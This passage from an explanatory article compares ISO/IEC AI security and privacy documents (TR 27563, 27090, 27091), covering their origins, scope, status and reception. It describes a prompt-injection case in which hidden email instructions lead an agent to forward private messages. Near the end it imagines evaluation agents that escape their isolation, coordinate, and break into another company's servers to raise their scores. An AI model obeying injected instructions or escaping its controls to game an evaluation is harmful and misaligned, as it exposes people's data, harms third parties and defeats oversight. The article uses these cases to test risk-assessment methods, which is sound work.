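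The draft's clearest link to TR 27563 is Annex B, a use-case template, since clause 6 of TR 27563 consists of templates. IsecT does not give the template's origin, but Kung worked on both documents, so WG 5 may well have adapted it from TR 27563. Use cases have a smaller role in the draft, since its main clauses are about risks.

IsecT finds the draft's perspective "rather academic". It objects that the draft largely leaves out the decision whether to build an AI system at all. Another objection concerns people who withdraw their consent after a developer has trained a model on their data. Unlike a database, a trained model usually has no separate record of each person that the developer could delete.

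SC 27's members had until the end of February 2026 to vote on the draft. The final version entered the formal approval stage on 13 July 2026, the latest step listed in ISS's catalogue entry. A final draft normally needs only one more national vote before publication.

### ISO/IEC 27090 on security threats

WG 4 took over the security work as PWI 7699 and started developing a standard in 2022. IPEN does not say which standard PWI 7699 became, but the project's title, on "security threats and failures" in AI, matches the title of an early draft of ISO/IEC 27090, given in full in *Cybersecurity of AI and Standardisation* (Bezombes, Brunessaux and Cadzow, 2023), a report for the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA. ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 27090 on 14 October 2026, according to ISS's *ISO/IEC 27090:2026* (2026).

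By then SC 27 had replaced "failures" in the title with "compromises". The new word suits the contents better because, as IsecT's *ISO/IEC 27090* points out, the standard is mainly about deliberate attacks and largely disregards design flaws, bugs, power problems and insiders. It covers at least a dozen types of attack, with about a page of advice on each that describes the attack, its possible consequences and ways to detect and mitigate it. An annex maps the attacks to the stages of a system's life and to the assets they threaten.

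The drafters had to keep up with changing technology. The list of six attacks that Hibbard reproduced in 2024 from a committee draft did not include prompt injection, in which an attacker gives a language model instructions that change its behaviour, but the published standard covers it. IsecT's *AI security standard 27090*, a blog post from shortly before the standard was published, criticises the "tedium and risks" of ISO's slow procedures and notes that the project began in the year ChatGPT appeared.

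### How the three documents differ

| | TR 27563 | ISO/IEC 27090 | ISO/IEC 27091 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Assess security and privacy in an AI application | Understand, detect and mitigate attacks on AI systems | Identify, evaluate and treat privacy risks in AI systems |
| Starting point | Use cases | Threats across the life cycle | Privacy risks across the life cycle |
| Working group | WG 5 | WG 4 | WG 5 |
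| Type | Technical report | International Standard (guidance) | International Standard (guidance), in final draft |
| Latest status | Published May 2023 | Published October 2026 | Final draft registered July 2026 |

The starting point affects what an analyst is likely to miss. A hospital that starts with its own use case will think about its patients, staff and suppliers, but may overlook an attack nobody on the team has heard of. An analyst who starts with a list of attacks will check each one, but may overlook harm that needs no attacker, such as managers using Norma's recordings to monitor factory staff.

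TR 27563 covers security and privacy separately but in one document. Its successors come from different working groups, and an organisation that wants to cover both subjects now has to combine them itself. The draft of 27091 refers readers to 27090 for wider security matters, but this does not resolve a conflict such as the one over the bank's transaction data.

An International Standard has a higher status than a technical report, but these two offer guidance and do not set requirements. This matters under EU law, where a product that meets a harmonised standard benefits from a "presumption of conformity": authorities presume that it complies with the legal requirements the standard covers. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) notes that ISO/IEC 27090 provides no such presumption for either the AI Act or the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the security of digital products. (The paper places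 the standard in SC 42, but DIN's *ISO/IEC FDIS 27090* (2026) lists it under SC 27's WG 4.)

CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18282* (2026), a separate European draft from May 2026, is meant to support the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements for high-risk systems. It takes its definition of a data poisoning attack, with small changes, from the draft of ISO/IEC 27090, so SC 27's security work has already influenced a text that may have legal effect.

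The European draft also resembles TR 27563 in the order of its steps. A provider describes the system's circumstances, identifies vulnerabilities and threats, determines the risks, selects measures and tests them. Most risk management follows a similar order, so the resemblance is not evidence of borrowing. The draft appears to go further than TR 27563 by including a clause on acceptance criteria for the tests.

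TR 27563 may also have been SC 27's first publication on AI. IPEN lists no earlier SC 27 document with AI in its title. The closest is a 2020 standard on security and privacy in big data systems. But IPEN leaves out standards that cover only security, so SC 27 could have published one of those on AI before May 2023.

### Reception

In ENISA's report, published in March 2023, two months before TR 27563, Bezombes and colleagues listed the drafts of TR 27563 and ISO/IEC 27090 as documents that "explore AI more specifically" than SC 27's general security standards. They said it was "premature to evaluate the impacts", a comment about timing that doesn't judge the drafts' quality. Their entry for TR 27563 used an old title, beginning "Impact of", that SC 27 had dropped by May 2022.

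Bezombes and colleagues also argued in their report that general standards such as ISO/IEC 27001 can reduce some AI risks if organisations have guidance on applying them to AI, and that choosing the right security measures depends on analysing the particular system. TR 27563 offers a procedure for that analysis.

SC 42, the committee that collected the use cases, has since referred readers to the report in the final draft of TR 24030's second edition (ISO/IEC, 2023). The reference is useful, but it does not show that SC 42 used the report's findings to select or rewrite any of the cases.

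The reviewer at IsecT was less encouraging. In February 2026, the website's entire commentary on TR 27563 was still "Cue tumbleweed ...", a joke about silence. The same website has several paragraphs of criticism of two other AI standards, 27090 and 27091. The joke presumably means that the report had attracted little attention, but it is one person's impression and not evidence of whether the method works.

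At least one paper has cited the report. *AI Safety Assurance for Automated Vehicles* (Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues, 2024) lists it as a reference in a survey of research, standards and regulation. The citation shows that some researchers in vehicle safety know of the report, but it is much weaker evidence of use than an account of someone applying the seven steps to a vehicle would be.

TR 27563 may have more users than its citations suggest. Companies rarely publish their risk assessments, because these describe weaknesses that an attacker could exploit. There is no certificate for following the report, so there is no register of organisations that do. Some readers may also use only the free analysis of the 132 cases. The public record shows little influence, but it is unknown how many organisations have tried the method privately.

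### The age of the use cases

The most serious objection to the report today is that it surveys an earlier generation of AI. Experts submitted all 132 cases by November 2019, three years before ChatGPT was released. The second edition of TR 24030, with cases submitted up to June 2022, is also dated. The abbreviations that ISO/IEC extracted from those cases include BERT, a 2018 language model, but not LLM (large language model).

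The age of the surveyed systems matters because a use case normally describes one application with one purpose. The lending system in "Loan in 7 minutes", for example, takes data about a company and produces an offer. A general-purpose model can write that offer, translate a medical letter or search a program for security flaws, and the company that trains it cannot list everyone it will affect. An agent, a model that uses software tools to carry out tasks, adds another difficulty because it chooses some of its own actions. A survey of older systems provides few examples of either problem.

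In the report's defence, its steps do not depend on its particular use cases. Suppose a company gives an agent access to employees' email so that it can answer routine questions. The ecosystem includes everyone who can email the company, because an outsider could hide instructions in an email. The main concern is the confidentiality of the mailbox, and the risk is that the agent follows hidden instructions and forwards private messages. As a control, the company could require an employee to approve anything the agent sends outside. For assurance, a tester could send emails with planted instructions and count how often the agent follows them.

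The plan would also need to cover changes to the model. Ullrich and colleagues explain that fine-tuning, which adapts a trained model to a particular task, changes the model's behaviour and makes earlier safety checks obsolete. A company that builds on a general-purpose model would need to repeat its tests after fine-tuning and whenever the supplier replaces the model.

This defence works fairly well for a single, well-defined use of a general model, but less well for the model's developer, who would have to assess thousands of uses or choose a few and hope they are typical. The steps also rely on the analyst already knowing about attacks such as prompt injection. ISO/IEC 27090 can supply that knowledge, so TR 27563 is more useful when read with it.

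### A test on agents that escape an evaluation

A hypothetical incident is a harder test. Suppose a developer runs a thousand copies of an agent in a cybersecurity evaluation and believes it has isolated them from one another and from the internet. The agents find a way to exchange messages, and some of them break into another company's servers to look for information that would raise their scores.

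An analyst following TR 27563 would first describe the ecosystem. The other company belongs in it only if the agents can reach the outside world, so an analyst who trusted the isolation would probably leave the company out. An analyst who chose a single agent as the system of interest would also have little reason to ask how a thousand of them might cooperate.

At the risk step, the analyst would have to imagine the agents as attackers, and neither of the newer security documents would prompt this. IsecT notes that ISO/IEC 27090 covers threats to an AI system that worry its owner and excludes AI systems that attack other AI systems. CEN-CENELEC likewise define cybersecurity for AI as resilience against "malicious third parties", whereas in this example the third party is the victim.

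An analyst is most likely to notice the risk at the assurance step, which involves checking for evidence that each control works, including isolation. A tester could tell a few agents to try to contact one another or an outside server. This test is valuable for systems whose behaviour is hard to foresee, because nobody has to predict why an agent would want to break out.

Both the objection and the defence are partly right in this case. The survey of 132 older cases would give the analyst little help, but following one of the general steps could expose the weakness. However, it is easy to fit an event under a broad heading such as "assurance" once the outcome is known. A fairer test would be to give the steps to analysts who know only the evaluation plan and see how many question the isolation.

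The assessment might also never start, because TR 27563 deals with applications of AI and these agents break out during an evaluation. A developer that assessed only the products it offers to customers would have no use case to put through the seven steps.
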